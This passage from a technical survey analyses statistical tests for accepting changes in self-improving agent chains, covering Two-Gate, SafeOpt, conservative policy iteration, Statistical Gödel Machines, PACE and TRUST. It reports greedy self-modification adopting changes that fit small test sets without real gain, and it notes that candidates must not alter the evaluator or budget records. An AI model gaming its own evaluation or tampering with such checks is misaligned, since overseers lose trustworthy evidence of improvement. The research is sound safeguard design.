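The gain required by the first gate must also exceed the worst loss the second gate allows, with a margin for estimation error. If the incumbent fails a share Z of the tasks, this worst loss is (1 − Z)·d. For example, with Z = 0.3 and d = 0.05, the loss on the retained tasks could reach 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. If the first gate requires 5 points and all measurements are exact, every adopted candidate has a certified gain of 1.5 points, even one that adds 9 points on the failed tasks.

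This method leads to a ceiling. The failed tasks can never contribute more than the remaining gap to a perfect score. Once that gap is smaller than the worst loss allowed on the retained tasks, no candidate can pass, even one that makes no mistakes at all. Cai and colleagues show that adoption is possible only while

incumbent's score < 1 − (1 − Z)·d − e

where e is the combined error in three estimates: the rewards on individual tasks, the change on retained tasks and the failure rate.

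Suppose the agent either passes or fails each task. With exact measurements and d = 0.05, the climb stops when the agent passes about 95% of its tasks. Measurement error can lower this ceiling a great deal. Cai and colleagues give an example with 1,000 failed tasks, 2,000 stored task records and 20,000 runs of each agent per task, which makes e about 0.10. When the error in the measured gain on failed tasks is also included, the ceiling falls to about 78%. A test of that size would take around 100 million runs.

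The test needs so many runs because the second gate measures the size of the change on each task. If an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task, two sets of runs will differ by chance, and the average absolute difference will look like a real change. This effect can be as large as 0.41 with three runs per task, but is at most 0.005 with 20,000. A test of the overall score alone needs fewer runs because upward and downward errors on separate tasks cancel out. In return for the extra runs, Two-Gate limits how much the agent's performance changes on tasks that already went well, which an owner may value even when the overall score is rising.

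Cai and colleagues also give an alternative called Measured-margin. It replaces the worst loss the cap allows with the candidate's measured loss plus an error allowance, and it ignores improvements on the retained tasks. On the same data, with matching limits and error allowances, it accepts every candidate that Two-Gate accepts and some that Two-Gate rejects.

One of their constructions shows the difference. Suppose a fifth of tasks are difficult ones that the detector always marks as failed, although the agent earns an average reward of 0.90 on them. The agent earns a perfect 1 on the others, so its overall score is 0.98. With d = 0.05, Two-Gate would require a gain of more than 0.04, but only 0.02 is left. A candidate that raises the average on the difficult tasks to 0.95 and harms nothing would raise the overall score to 0.99. Measured-margin can accept this candidate if the test is large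 enough. The ceiling at 0.96 therefore came from how Two-Gate counts losses, and better policies existed above it.

Measurement error still limits the new rule, and reducing that error takes more data and more runs as the remaining gap u shrinks. In this construction, the numbers of failed tasks, stored records and runs per task that Cai and colleagues' design needs each grow roughly as 1/u². Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples each number and increases the total number of runs by a factor of about 16.

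They also prove a lower bound for any test that approves a worse candidate at most one time in eight and approves a good one at least half the time. In the worst case, such a test needs an average of at least Z/(10u) runs of the candidate. For the agent at 0.98, that is a single run, so the bound is little guide to how many runs are needed in practice. It does establish that the minimum must at least double whenever the gap halves. The sixteenfold growth comes from estimating every task's reward separately. Cai and colleagues note that, for this pair of agents, using a bound that accounts for the small variance of the rewards makes the required number of runs grow only with 1/u, as it does for the sign test.

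### When the search has nothing to offer

A candidate can pass the test only if the search proposes it. Cai and colleagues call the probability that a single proposal meets the requirements "reachability". If reachability is 5%, 20 independent proposals have a 64% chance of including at least one that meets the requirements. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 2%. Reachability can change with each adoption, because the adopted agent writes the next proposals.

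Cai and colleagues give an example in which it drops to zero. The starting agent can solve only one of four equally common tasks, so it scores 0.25. Its first proposed change solves a second task without harming anything. The test correctly approves the change, and the score rises to 0.50. The example then has two versions, which differ in how the harness responds to the next change. In one, that change solves a third task and raises the score to 0.75. In the other, neither that change nor any later one affects any task, so the agent stays at 0.50 permanently.

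The first round is identical in both versions, including the proposals, the test results and the adopted agent, so no analysis of that round could predict which version the agent is in. The example is artificial because it allows a code change to have any effect at all, and it doesn't show how often real agents get stuck. But it does rule out a general guarantee that one successful round will lead to another. That guarantee would need a further assumption about how changes to a harness affect later changes.

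When a real chain stalls, the cause may be the search or the test. Cai and colleagues tried to separate the two on DS-1000, a set of data science coding problems. They used each of three methods to generate 96 proposed changes to an agent's harness. The original test used 48 tasks in each of four settings. They then reran the proposals, including the rejected ones, on 56 other tasks per setting.

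A proposal met the target if failed tasks contributed at least 0.05 and the average change on retained tasks was at most 0.50. On the additional tasks, between 26% and 39% of proposals met it, depending on the method, while the original test approved only 2 of the 288 proposals. The percentages are imprecise estimates, with a 90% interval of 14% to 65% for the most successful method. The limit on retained tasks is also loose enough that a proposal can meet the target and still lower the overall score, so the percentages don't show how many proposals were real improvements.

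The evidence is better for one rejected proposal, where further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the additional tasks. In the original test, its estimated contribution from failed tasks was 14.6 points, but the lower bound was 3.8, below the required 5. By the 21/μ² formula, certifying a true gain of 5.6 points could take about 6,800 tasks, so a test with 48 tasks would often miss it. In this case, the search had already found an improvement, and the obstacle was the small test.

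### Crossing a region of worse policies

Sometimes a better policy exists, but every gradual route to it passes through worse ones. Suppose a data-processing agent scores 60 when it saves files in an old format and opens them with an old parser. With a new format and a new parser, it would score 90. If it changes only one of the two, most files fail to open and it scores 20. A chain that makes one change at a time stops at 60, because either first step would lose 40 points.

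A rule against losses still allows the policy that makes both changes, because the test compares only the incumbent and the candidate and would approve a jump from 60 to 90. But a search that makes only small moves will never propose both changes together, and a test that relies on the incumbent's records will have no examples of the combination. An agent can try the combination directly in a sandbox, but a medical treatment can't be tried that way.

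SafeOpt gives a precise description of the case where every trial has to be safe. Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced it in 2015, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, for tuning a system through trials that must not fall below a safety threshold h. The operators begin with at least one setting that they know to be safe. They also know a number L that limits how much the score can change per unit of distance between settings. A new setting x counts as safe to try if some setting x′ already in the safe set satisfies

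score(x′) − e − L·distance(x, x′) ≥ h

where e is now the required accuracy of measurement. Adding every setting that meets this condition, and repeating until there are no more to add, produces the reachable safe set. SafeOpt's guarantee is that, with high probability, every trial stays above the threshold and the search eventually finds a setting within e of the best one in this set. Better settings outside the set don't count.

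For example, suppose a machine's score falls steadily from 70 at setting 2 to 45 at setting 5, then rises steadily to 95 at setting 8. The safety threshold is 50, and the score can change by at most 20 points per unit. With exact measurements, the operators can conclude from the score at setting 2 that everything up to setting 3 is safe. Setting 3 scores about 62, which extends the safe range to about 3.6, and a trial at 3.6 extends it to about 3.9. The extensions keep shrinking, and the range never goes beyond 4.4, where the score reaches the threshold. Settings 5.3 to 8 are also safe and include the best one, but the operators can't establish this without trying something unsafe or learning more about the machine.

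SafeOpt keeps the threshold fixed. If the threshold rose to the current setting's score, as it does in a chain that allows no losses between rounds, the range in this example could not expand from setting 2. Even a dip from 70 to 69 would block a gradual climb. More data would make the measurements more accurate but would not remove the dip.

### Conservative policy iteration

In some problems, careful use of data can remove the dip. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) introduced conservative policy iteration, which guarantees a gain in each round and bounds both the number of rounds and how far the final policy falls short of the best one.

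The method requires starting episodes in states drawn from a chosen restart distribution, usually using a simulator. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this is a weaker requirement than being able to start the simulator in any state on request. The restart distribution can put extra weight on states where good performance matters but which the current policy rarely visits.

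The score weights a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ keeps the score between 0 and 1 if each reward does the same. The advantage of an action is the change in this score if the system takes that action once and then follows the incumbent. A candidate's policy advantage, A, is the average advantage of its actions over the states the incumbent visits after restarts.

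A positive A does not guarantee that the candidate is better than the incumbent. Once it is in use, the candidate may reach other states where its actions are poor. Conservative policy iteration therefore adopts only a small part of it. In every state, it sets

new policy = (1 − α)·incumbent + α·candidate

so the system chooses as the candidate would with probability α, and otherwise as the incumbent would. With a small α, the new policy visits nearly the same states as before. *Safe Policy Iteration*, a later paper on the same approach, gives the reason this helps: the values estimated for one policy predict another's performance well when the two lead to similar states.

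The gain from the mixture is at least

αA/(1 − γ) − 2α²/(1 − γ)²

The first term is the expected benefit of the candidate's actions. The second is an upper limit on the damage from visiting different states. Because this limit grows with the square of α, a small enough step always raises the score when A is positive. Choosing α = (1 − γ)·A/4 guarantees a gain of at least A²/8. For example, if γ = 0.95 and A = 0.1, then α is 0.00125. The system follows the candidate in about one of every 800 actions, and its score rises by at least 0.00125.

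To decide when to stop, the method uses an accuracy level θ. Each round goes as follows:

1. Find a candidate whose policy advantage is within θ of the highest possible.
2. Estimate its advantage to within θ/3, using new episodes from the restart distribution.
3. If the estimate is below 2θ/3, stop and return the incumbent.
4. Otherwise, subtract θ/3 from the estimate, use the result to set α, and adopt the mixture.

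The method updates only when the true advantage is at least θ/3, so each update raises the score by at least θ²/72. Since the score cannot exceed 1, there are at most 72/θ² updates, or 7,200 when θ = 0.1. When the method stops, no policy has a policy advantage of 2θ or more over the incumbent. With high probability, all of these statements hold together.

A bound on the policy advantage does not yet show how close the final policy is to the best one. That depends on coverage. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the best policy visits a state and how often an episode restarts there. The final policy then falls short of the best by at most

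2θ·C / (1 − γ)²

If the best policy visits a state that restarts never produce, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an online list of results of this kind, describes the guarantee as one "given an oracle to the optimal state distribution". This means someone has to know which states the best policy would visit before the system has learned that policy.

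In the file format example, good restarts let the agent reach the better policy without passing through a worse one, because it can learn to use the new parser before it starts saving files in the new format. In normal use, the agent never encounters a file in the new format, so it has no reason to learn the new parser. Suppose half the practice episodes begin with such a file. The old parser scores 20 on these files and the new one scores 90, so the agent soon learns to use the new parser on them. Its score in normal use doesn't fall, because all the files there are still in the old format. Saving files in the new format then raises the score from 60 to 90.

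The method steadily improves the average score from the restart states, but it does not guarantee that the score from the usual starting states rises in each round. In the example, the first part of the change improves only the practice episodes, so a test on ordinary tasks would show no gain to certify.

The guarantees also require an enormous amount of work. With γ = 0.95 and C = 10, guaranteeing a final policy within 0.1 of the best requires a θ of 0.0000125, which allows up to about 460 billion updates, though a real run could stop much earlier. Thomas and colleagues found the method impractical even on their 4 × 4 grid, where a single change to the policy required more episodes than their plots covered. They note that Kakade and Langford meant their analysis to explain how the method scales to larger problems, not to provide a practical guarantee of safety.

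Large systems cannot store a separate value for each state, so they use function approximation, in which a model such as a neural network estimates values for many states at once. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of conservative policy iteration with function approximation yet guarantees improvement at every step. Errors in the estimated values can lead to updates that make the policy worse, even with unlimited data.

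Conservative policy iteration takes tiny steps because it has to allow for the worst that a change of a given size could do. A held-out test of the kind Thomas and colleagues use avoids much of this problem because it measures the candidate's own score. A tested chain can adopt a large change as soon as the data show that it works, and it can use any search method, including one with no guarantees. But it loses the bound on how far the final policy can be from the best one. When candidates stop passing, the test results alone don't show whether the chain is near the best policy or has only reached the limit of what its search can find.

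## How the chance of a wrong adoption grows with the number of rounds

A held-out test allows a chain to take large steps, but a candidate that should fail the test can still pass. A failure probability δ of 5% may be acceptable for a single test, but a chain repeats that risk in every round. The total risk depends on how many tests the team runs and how strict each one is.

Most of what follows uses the incumbent's score as the bar, so a wrong adoption means adopting a candidate that is worse than the incumbent or equally good.

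### Adding up the risks

Each round makes a wrong adoption with probability at most δ. As in the previous section, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, because the sum counts any outcome with two errors twice. Over K rounds, therefore,

Pr( at least one wrong adoption ) ≤ δ + δ + … + δ = Kδ

This is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. It holds however strongly the rounds depend on one another.

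The bound tightens to 1 − (1 − δ)^K under the stronger condition that each test errs with probability at most δ whatever happened in the earlier rounds. The chain then gets through one round without an error with probability at least 1 − δ, two rounds with probability at least (1 − δ)², and all K rounds with probability at least (1 − δ)^K. The rounds don't have to be independent, since each candidate may depend on everything before it. But the team has to draw the data for each test after settling on the candidate.

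With δ = 0.05, the two formulas give:

| Rounds (K) | Kδ | 1 − (1 − δ)^K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 50 | no limit | 0.92 |

With twenty rounds of tests at the 5% level, the union bound Kδ equals 1, so it no longer limits the probability of a wrong adoption. The average number of wrong adoptions is still at most Kδ, which here is one.

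All these figures are upper bounds. A wrong adoption can happen only when the candidate is no improvement, and most tests have an error rate below δ. But K is the total number of tests, including those that end in rejection, so a chain with twenty tests and three adoptions has K = 20.

The 2015 paper that introduced Daedalus incorrectly stated that, over k iterations, the chance that a policy below the bar is added to the safe list is at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ, which Thomas's thesis had already given. For ten iterations with δ = 5%, the correction raises the limit from 10% to 50%.

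Thomas leaves open whether the formula 1 − (1 − δ)^k also holds for Daedalus, because its rounds share training data. The argument above allows for shared training data, since it lets candidates depend on the past. But it doesn't cover successive tests that share data, which can happen in Daedalus because it keeps its test episodes after a rejection.

### Fixing the total in advance

A team can instead choose a failure probability δ for the whole chain, called the error budget, and divide it among the rounds. If the team knows that it will run K tests, it can run each one at δ/K. For ten rounds and a total of 5%, that is 0.5% per test. The formula for independent tests would allow 0.51%, so the choice between the two hardly matters here.

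If nobody knows how long the chain will run, the shares have to shrink fast enough for an endless series of them to stay within the total. One such schedule gives round k a failure probability of

δ / [k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the second part of each term cancels the first part of the next. The first K shares therefore add up to δ·(1 − 1/(K + 1)), which is always less than δ. With δ = 5%, the first three tests use significance levels of 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%.

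A stricter test needs more data, but not in proportion. Let α be the failure probability of one test and β the chance that it misses a candidate with a true gain of μ. For the paired test based on Hoeffding's inequality, a sufficient sample size is

n = (2/μ²) · ( √log(1/α) + √log(1/β) )²

With α = 5% and β = 10%, this is the 21/μ² of the previous section. Because α enters only through its logarithm, the schedule stays affordable for a long time:

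| Round | Failure probability of the test | Sample size compared with a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.12 times |
| 2 | 0.83% | 1.30 times |
| 5 | 0.17% | 1.55 times |
| 10 | 0.045% | 1.75 times |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 3.0 times |

Shrinking gains increase the required sample size far more. In the earlier example of a chain that climbs from 0.40 to 0.94, the true gain falls from 12 points to 1.6 over ten rounds, which alone makes the last test about 55 times as large as the first. With a 5% chance of a wrong adoption allowed in each test, the ten tests needed about 223,000 samples, and the chance of any wrong adoption was at most 40%. The shrinking schedule lowers that limit to 5% but needs about 376,000 samples. Dividing the 5% equally among the tests would require only about 309,000, because the shrinking schedule sets the strictest levels for the tests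 that already need the most samples.

### A guarantee for the whole chain

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) turn such a budget into a complete procedure for systems that modify themselves, an idea they first proposed in an October 2025 preprint. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself once it has formally proved that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for a learning system judged by noisy measurements, so a Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) requires a certificate instead.

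Its guarantee rests on two conditions:

1. Given everything that happened before test k, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent passes with probability at most αₖ.
2. The team sets αₖ before it sees any data from test k, and the αₖ add up to at most δ however the chain unfolds.

The level αₖ may depend on the chain's history, so the proof uses its average over all possible histories. The first condition implies that the probability of a wrong adoption in round k is at most the average of αₖ. By the union bound, the probability of a wrong adoption in at least one round is at most the sum of these averages. That sum equals the average of the sum of the αₖ, which is at most δ by the second condition. The proof holds for infinite chains and for any mixture of good and bad candidates.

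So with probability at least 1 − δ, every adoption raises the score and the score never falls. This conclusion requires the evaluator and the mix of tasks to stay the same throughout, and the team must install the system it tested. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the chain will adopt anything, since a rule that rejects every candidate also satisfies it.

Much of the procedure is bookkeeping that protects these conditions. The team reserves αₖ before opening a test and doesn't get it back if the candidate fails or the test is interrupted. The count must continue when the program restarts. Candidates can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues also require the team to state exactly what it is certifying. If the test compares two trained models, the certificate covers the new model but not the training method that produced it, which might do worse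 on its next run.

### What the whole-chain budget bought in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tried SGM on a numerical problem small enough for them to calculate every true score. Simpson's rule estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. The system had to choose one of seven interval counts, from 8 to 64, and its score was the share of 36 functions for which the estimate fell within an error limit. Each proposal moved the setting one or two places up or down. Eight paired comparisons served as a quick screening, and a candidate that looked better went on to a full test with up to 1,024 more. With an error limit of 0.001, 2,000 simulated chains of 40 rounds gave these results:

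| Acceptance rule | Chains with a wrong adoption | Average final score | Comparisons per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Each full test at 5% | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| SGM, 5% for the whole chain | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The full tests prevented real damage, since every faulty chain under the screening rule had adopted a harmful change. But testing each candidate at 5% worked as well as SGM and used slightly fewer comparisons. With an error limit of 0.0001, even screening alone led to no wrong adoptions. All three rules ended at 60.96%, and SGM used about three times as many comparisons as screening.

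In a second set of simulations, the candidates were a random mix of strong gains, weak gains, changes with no effect and harmful changes. SGM made fewer errors here but also less progress. The table shows two of the four settings, with the score on an arbitrary scale that starts at zero.

| Size of a strong gain | Acceptance rule | Chains with a wrong adoption | Improvements adopted per chain | Final score |
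|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Each test at 5% | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | SGM | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | Each test at 5% | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | SGM | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

For 40 tests at 5%, the formula 1 − (1 − δ)^K puts the chance of a wrong adoption at no more than 87%, but only about 4% of chains made one. Candidates with no effect made up 30% of proposals, and 31% of them passed the screening, so fewer than four per chain reached the full test. About 1% of those passed it. Nearly all the wrong adoptions were changes with no effect. In each setting, at most one chain in 2,000 adopted a harmful change when each test ran at 5%, so SGM had very little harm left to prevent.

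SGM lost so many improvements partly because its tests couldn't go beyond 512 observations. For a candidate with a true gain of 0.10, Wu and colleagues calculate that such a test succeeds 28.7% of the time at a level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level for round ten. More sensitive tests exist, but even the best possible test with 512 observations would see its success rate fall from 73% to 15%. A team that can enlarge its tests can stay within the budget by collecting somewhat more data instead of missing these improvements.

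The only full run on a learning system had two rounds. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, which contains photographs in 100 categories. In each round, they continued training three copies at different learning rates, picked the best on one set of images, and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate set. The first candidate was right on 3,941 draws where the incumbent was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the incumbent was right, so it passed easily. The second had looked 0.4 points better during selection, but in the test the same counts were 401 and 405, so SGM kept the incumbent.

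On 12,804 images not used in either decision, the adopted model scored 77.4%, compared with 65.4% for the original. Continued training at the old learning rate reached only 68.8%, so most of the gain came from the new rate. The run shows that the procedure can adopt an improvement and then continue from it. It doesn't show any benefit from the whole-chain budget, because separate tests at 5% would have led to the same two decisions. An older run with 40 proposals and two adoptions is also on record, but Wu and colleagues don't count it as evidence. When they recalculated the bound for its second adoption, assuming 10 or 12 observations, the result was below zero.

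### Why a fixed budget can bring adoptions to an end

Under a schedule like δ/[k(k + 1)], later tests become ever stricter. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence available to the tests can't also grow ever stronger, the chain will adopt only finitely many candidates, even if it runs forever and good ones keep arriving.

Suppose each test uses at most ten observations, each a win or a loss. If a candidate has no effect, every sequence of ten results has probability 1/1,024. Under a good candidate, a sequence has probability at most 1, so it is at most 1,024 times as likely. Therefore, if a candidate with no effect passes with probability at most αₖ, any candidate passes with probability at most 1,024·αₖ. The αₖ sum to at most δ, so the average number of adoptions over an endless chain is at most 1,024·δ, or about 51 when δ = 5%.

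The general result replaces 1,024 with any fixed limit on how many times more likely a set of test results can be under the actual candidate than under one with no effect. For tests with 512 win-or-loss observations, the limit is about 10¹⁵⁴, so the bound is no use for predicting when a real chain would stop. Capping the number of observations doesn't guarantee such a limit for every kind of data, because some measurements can be arbitrarily more likely under one candidate than under the other.

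Using larger tests in later rounds avoids this ending. If the true gain stayed the same in every round, test size would only need to grow with the logarithm of the round number to keep a 90% chance of success. On a scale with a maximum score, however, the gains have to shrink, and detecting them requires test sizes that grow much faster than the error budget alone would require. Resetting the budget would also allow more adoptions, but the original δ would then no longer bound the chance of a wrong adoption over the whole chain.

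### Controlling each decision separately

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) instead limits the error of each decision, but not the total error over the run. Agents that rewrite their own prompts commonly keep any change that raises the score on a small set of examples. *PACE* targets this greedy rule, which has no error control.

PACE tests each candidate with a series of bets. It gives the incumbent and the candidate the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of its current money on each remaining problem. The money grows by half if only the candidate is right and halves if only the incumbent is right. PACE adopts the candidate when the money reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching 20, and thus of a wrong adoption, is at most 5%. This limit holds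 even though the test can stop at any moment, which saves evaluations when the difference is large.

The quickest way to reach 20 is eight wins in a row. SGM's level for round ten is 1 in 2,200, and the same bets would need 19 wins in a row to meet it.

ZayxShawn argues that corrections across rounds require knowing the number of tests in advance and use up the error budget so fast that good changes fail. The first objection applies if every round gets an equal share of δ, but not if round k gets δ/[k(k + 1)], which works for any number of rounds. The experiments give the second objection some support, because a rule that controlled errors across rounds entirely missed the one real improvement at a 1% level, while PACE found it at that level.

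The experiments used small Qwen2.5 language models on school mathematics. ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt so that one available edit would bring a large gain. Over five runs per model, the greedy rule adopted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on separate problems. PACE adopted only the one real improvement in each run. On the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points with little variation between runs, while the greedy rule gained 54 points with a standard deviation of 30.

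When there was no large gain to find and the models' answers varied at random, the greedy rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run and lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 5 points. PACE averaged fewer than one adopted change per three runs and kept accuracy within a point of its starting value.

The planted gains of 57 and 74 points were large enough for even a strict test to detect easily. PACE had only 40 problems, so eight wins without a loss meant an observed gain of at least 20 points. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them on average and the greedy rule captured all 18. A chain of one-point improvements would make no progress under a test of this size. The 40 problems were also the same in every round, which weakens the guarantee once earlier results begin to shape later candidates.

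### Controlling the share of bad adoptions

A chain with fifty good adoptions and one bad one fails SGM's standard, although most owners would be pleased with it. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) present TRUST, a method that instead limits the expected proportion of adoptions that are bad. They call this proportion the false evolution rate. An adoption is bad if it lowers the true score by at least a stated tolerance, which was 10 points in the main experiments. A run without adoptions has a rate of zero.

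TRUST starts with a budget q, spends part of it in each round, and sets the level of the test to

α = (budget spent this round) × (adoptions so far + 1)

With q = 30% split equally over 30 rounds, each round uses 1 percentage point of the budget. The test level is 1% before the first adoption, 2% after one adoption and 5% after four. Each adoption therefore makes later tests easier to pass, whereas SGM's tests become harder regardless of the results.

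The proof relies on the fact that each bad adoption makes up a smaller share of a longer list. If r candidates have already passed and the next adoption is bad, the final list contains at least r + 1 adoptions, so this error adds at most 1/(r + 1) to the bad share. The error happens with probability at most α, so its expected contribution is at most α/(r + 1), which is the budget that the round used. All the rounds together use at most q, so the expected bad share is at most q. The proof also needs each test to be valid, which takes an additional correction and assumption because TRUST reuses the same examples.

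A language model reads the proposed change and the earlier results, then assigns more of the budget to candidates that look promising. Poor judgement can waste budget but can't break the guarantee, because the model sets the level for each candidate before that candidate's test results arrive. In the one setting where Gao and colleagues removed the language model, the final score fell from 44.9% to 43.8%, a difference smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

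The main comparison covered three benchmarks: HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, DROP, which requires reasoning over paragraphs, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, ran the agents. Each acceptance rule worked through 30 rounds with five random seeds in each of the six settings. Up to 40 examples per round decided the adoptions, and 300 separate examples measured the results. SGM appeared in two versions, one with Hoeffding's inequality and one with a Bernstein bound. The averages over the six settings are:

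| Acceptance rule | Final gain (points) | Adoptions without improvement | Largest drop during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Hoeffding | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| SGM, Bernstein | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 0.05 |

In experiments, TRUST cut the share of adoptions without improvement from 45.59% to 2.78%. This count is stricter than the one its theorem uses, because it includes every adoption that failed to raise the measured score. The theorem alone would allow 30% of adoptions to lose 10 points or more.

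TRUST's advantage in gain is modest. It finished 2.4 points above PACE on average and beat it in all six settings, though in some the difference was smaller than the uncertainty. The greedy rule finished higher than TRUST in two settings. TRUST ended with a score similar to the greedy rule's even though it accepted only 11% to 21% of the real improvements, compared with 38% to 60% for the greedy rule.

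### How the settings affect the comparison

The two versions of SGM adopted a total of three changes in 60 runs. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that controlling errors over the whole chain is conservative in practice, but their settings suggest a different cause.

SGM divided a total failure probability of 50% across its rounds, giving round t 50%/(t·H), where H is about 4. The first test ran at 12.5%, which is looser than PACE's 5%, but with 40 examples Hoeffding's inequality still requires an observed gain of 32 points in the first round and 47 points in the tenth. A single Hoeffding test at 5%, with no allowance for further rounds, would require 39 points. The standard empirical Bernstein bound does not help with so few examples, since it requires more than 33 points in the first round even if the candidate's advantage is the same on every example.

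A more sensitive test would have made the same budget much easier to meet. With PACE's bets, the first round's level of 12.5% requires six full wins without a loss, or a gain of 15 points on 40 examples. The tenth round requires eleven wins without a loss, or 27.5 points. If answers are either right or wrong, the exact test that Wu and colleagues used on ImageNet-100 is even more sensitive, and three wins without a loss would pass in the first round.

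TRUST also had an advantage over its rivals in its 10-point tolerance. It tests whether a candidate is less than 10 points worse than the incumbent, so even a tie counts slightly in the candidate's favour. When Gao and colleagues set the tolerance to zero on HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, TRUST adopted nothing either. It gained 4.9 points with a 5-point tolerance and 11.6 with a 10-point tolerance. PACE gained 10.2 points in the same setting without any tolerance.

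The experiment therefore compares combinations of criterion, test and tolerance. It gives good evidence against the greedy rule, which used the same small samples and kept adopting changes that didn't help. It doesn't show how much a whole-chain guarantee reduces progress, since that would require giving every rule the same test, the same tolerance and enough examples. The agents also began with planted weaknesses, so large early gains were available to any rule that could detect them.

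### What one wrong adoption costs

None of these limits accounts for how harmful each error is. Adopting a change with no effect wastes little beyond the work of installing it. Adopting a harmful one lowers the score until a later round makes up the loss. If candidates are compared with the incumbent's score, it also lowers the threshold for the next candidate.

In the TRUST experiments, a single wrong adoption lowered a programming agent's average score on the 300 separate problems from 75.1% to 67.0%. In round 17, the agent's greedy rule adopted an instruction to check each program against the first supplied example before finishing. On 40 problems, the instruction raised four scores and lowered two, and the average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%. One new program passed the first example but failed four of its five test cases, because that example didn't include the situation the program mishandled.

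One wrong adoption doesn't invalidate the other rounds. A chain with 54 points of real gains and one loss of 8 still ends 46 points above its start. The chance of at least one wrong adoption can therefore be 40% even when the chance of ending below π0 is very small.

Large losses are also much less likely than small ones if the test is large. The 5% limit applies to a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent. With 2,000 questions and the Hoeffding test, a candidate that is truly 5 points worse passes with a probability of at most about 1 in 58,000. Over a thousand such tests, the chance of adopting any candidate that bad stays below 2%, even with no error budget. With 40 questions, the same inequality allows such a candidate to pass a single test up to about 2% of the time. Larger tests therefore reduce the risk of serious losses over a long chain, and they can also detect smaller gains.

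Restoring an earlier policy (rollback) can repair the score if the team has kept that policy and detects the loss, which requires another comparison on new data. By the 21/μ² formula, about 3,300 questions are enough to detect a loss of 8 points reliably, but detecting a loss of 1 point could take about 211,000. A team that restores the old policy whenever it looks better will also undo some real improvements by chance.

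Restoring a policy doesn't restore everything else. Wu and colleagues note that the resources already spent may be gone, along with opportunities the chain would have had on a different path. The team also can't recover the failure probability it used on the test. If the policy sets doses, rollback changes the next patient's treatment but doesn't undo wrong doses already given.

The appropriate error control depends on how much of the damage a rollback can undo. For a prompt that a team can replace in minutes, it may be enough to limit the chance of error in each decision or the share of adoptions that are bad, and this lets the team adopt more improvements. A dosing policy justifies limiting the chance of any wrong adoption across the whole chain, with tests large enough to detect improvements under that stricter limit.

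## Small tolerated losses, and whether to test against the last policy or the first

A chain can make the policy worse even if none of its tests makes an error. With a tolerance ε above zero, a candidate that scores slightly below the incumbent can be correctly certified, and the small losses from a series of such candidates can add up to a large one.

### How correct certificates add up to a loss

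Owners have good reasons to accept a small loss. A new model may score the same as the old one but cost half as much to run. A test that requires an improvement would reject it at least 95% of the time, however many questions the team used. If the team allows a loss of up to ε = 5 points, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent is 5 points above the bar. It passes a test of 8,400 questions at least 90% of the time, by the 21/μ² formula.

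If every certificate is correct, each adoption lowers the score by at most ε. After K adoptions, therefore,

final score ≥ starting score − Kε

A chain that starts at 80 points and tolerates a loss of 2 points per round could be at 60 after ten adoptions.

The TRUST experiments in the previous section used a tolerance of 0.10 per round over 30 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tolerated losses could add up to 3.0, three times the whole range of scores, so the certificates put no useful limit on the total loss. TRUST's theorem doesn't limit it either, because it covers only losses of 0.10 or more. The evidence that the agents kept their gains comes from separate problems, on which their scores hardly fell during the runs. Reports on chains with a tolerance this wide should include such observed losses alongside the guarantee.

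Larger tests don't prevent the decline and can make it more likely. Suppose ε is 5 points, a candidate is truly 2.5 points worse than the incumbent, and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 2,000 questions, the Hoeffding test has an error allowance of 5.5 points, so the candidate must score at least 0.5 points better than the incumbent to pass, which it will almost never do. With 20,000 questions, the allowance falls to 1.7 points, so the candidate will nearly always pass because it only has to score no more than 3.3 points below the incumbent.

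Whether a chain declines in practice depends on the policies its search finds. If most of them are improvements, the chain will rarely accept a loss, but if the search looks for policies that are simpler or use fewer resources, the chain may accept a small loss in every round.

### Bio-creep in medical software

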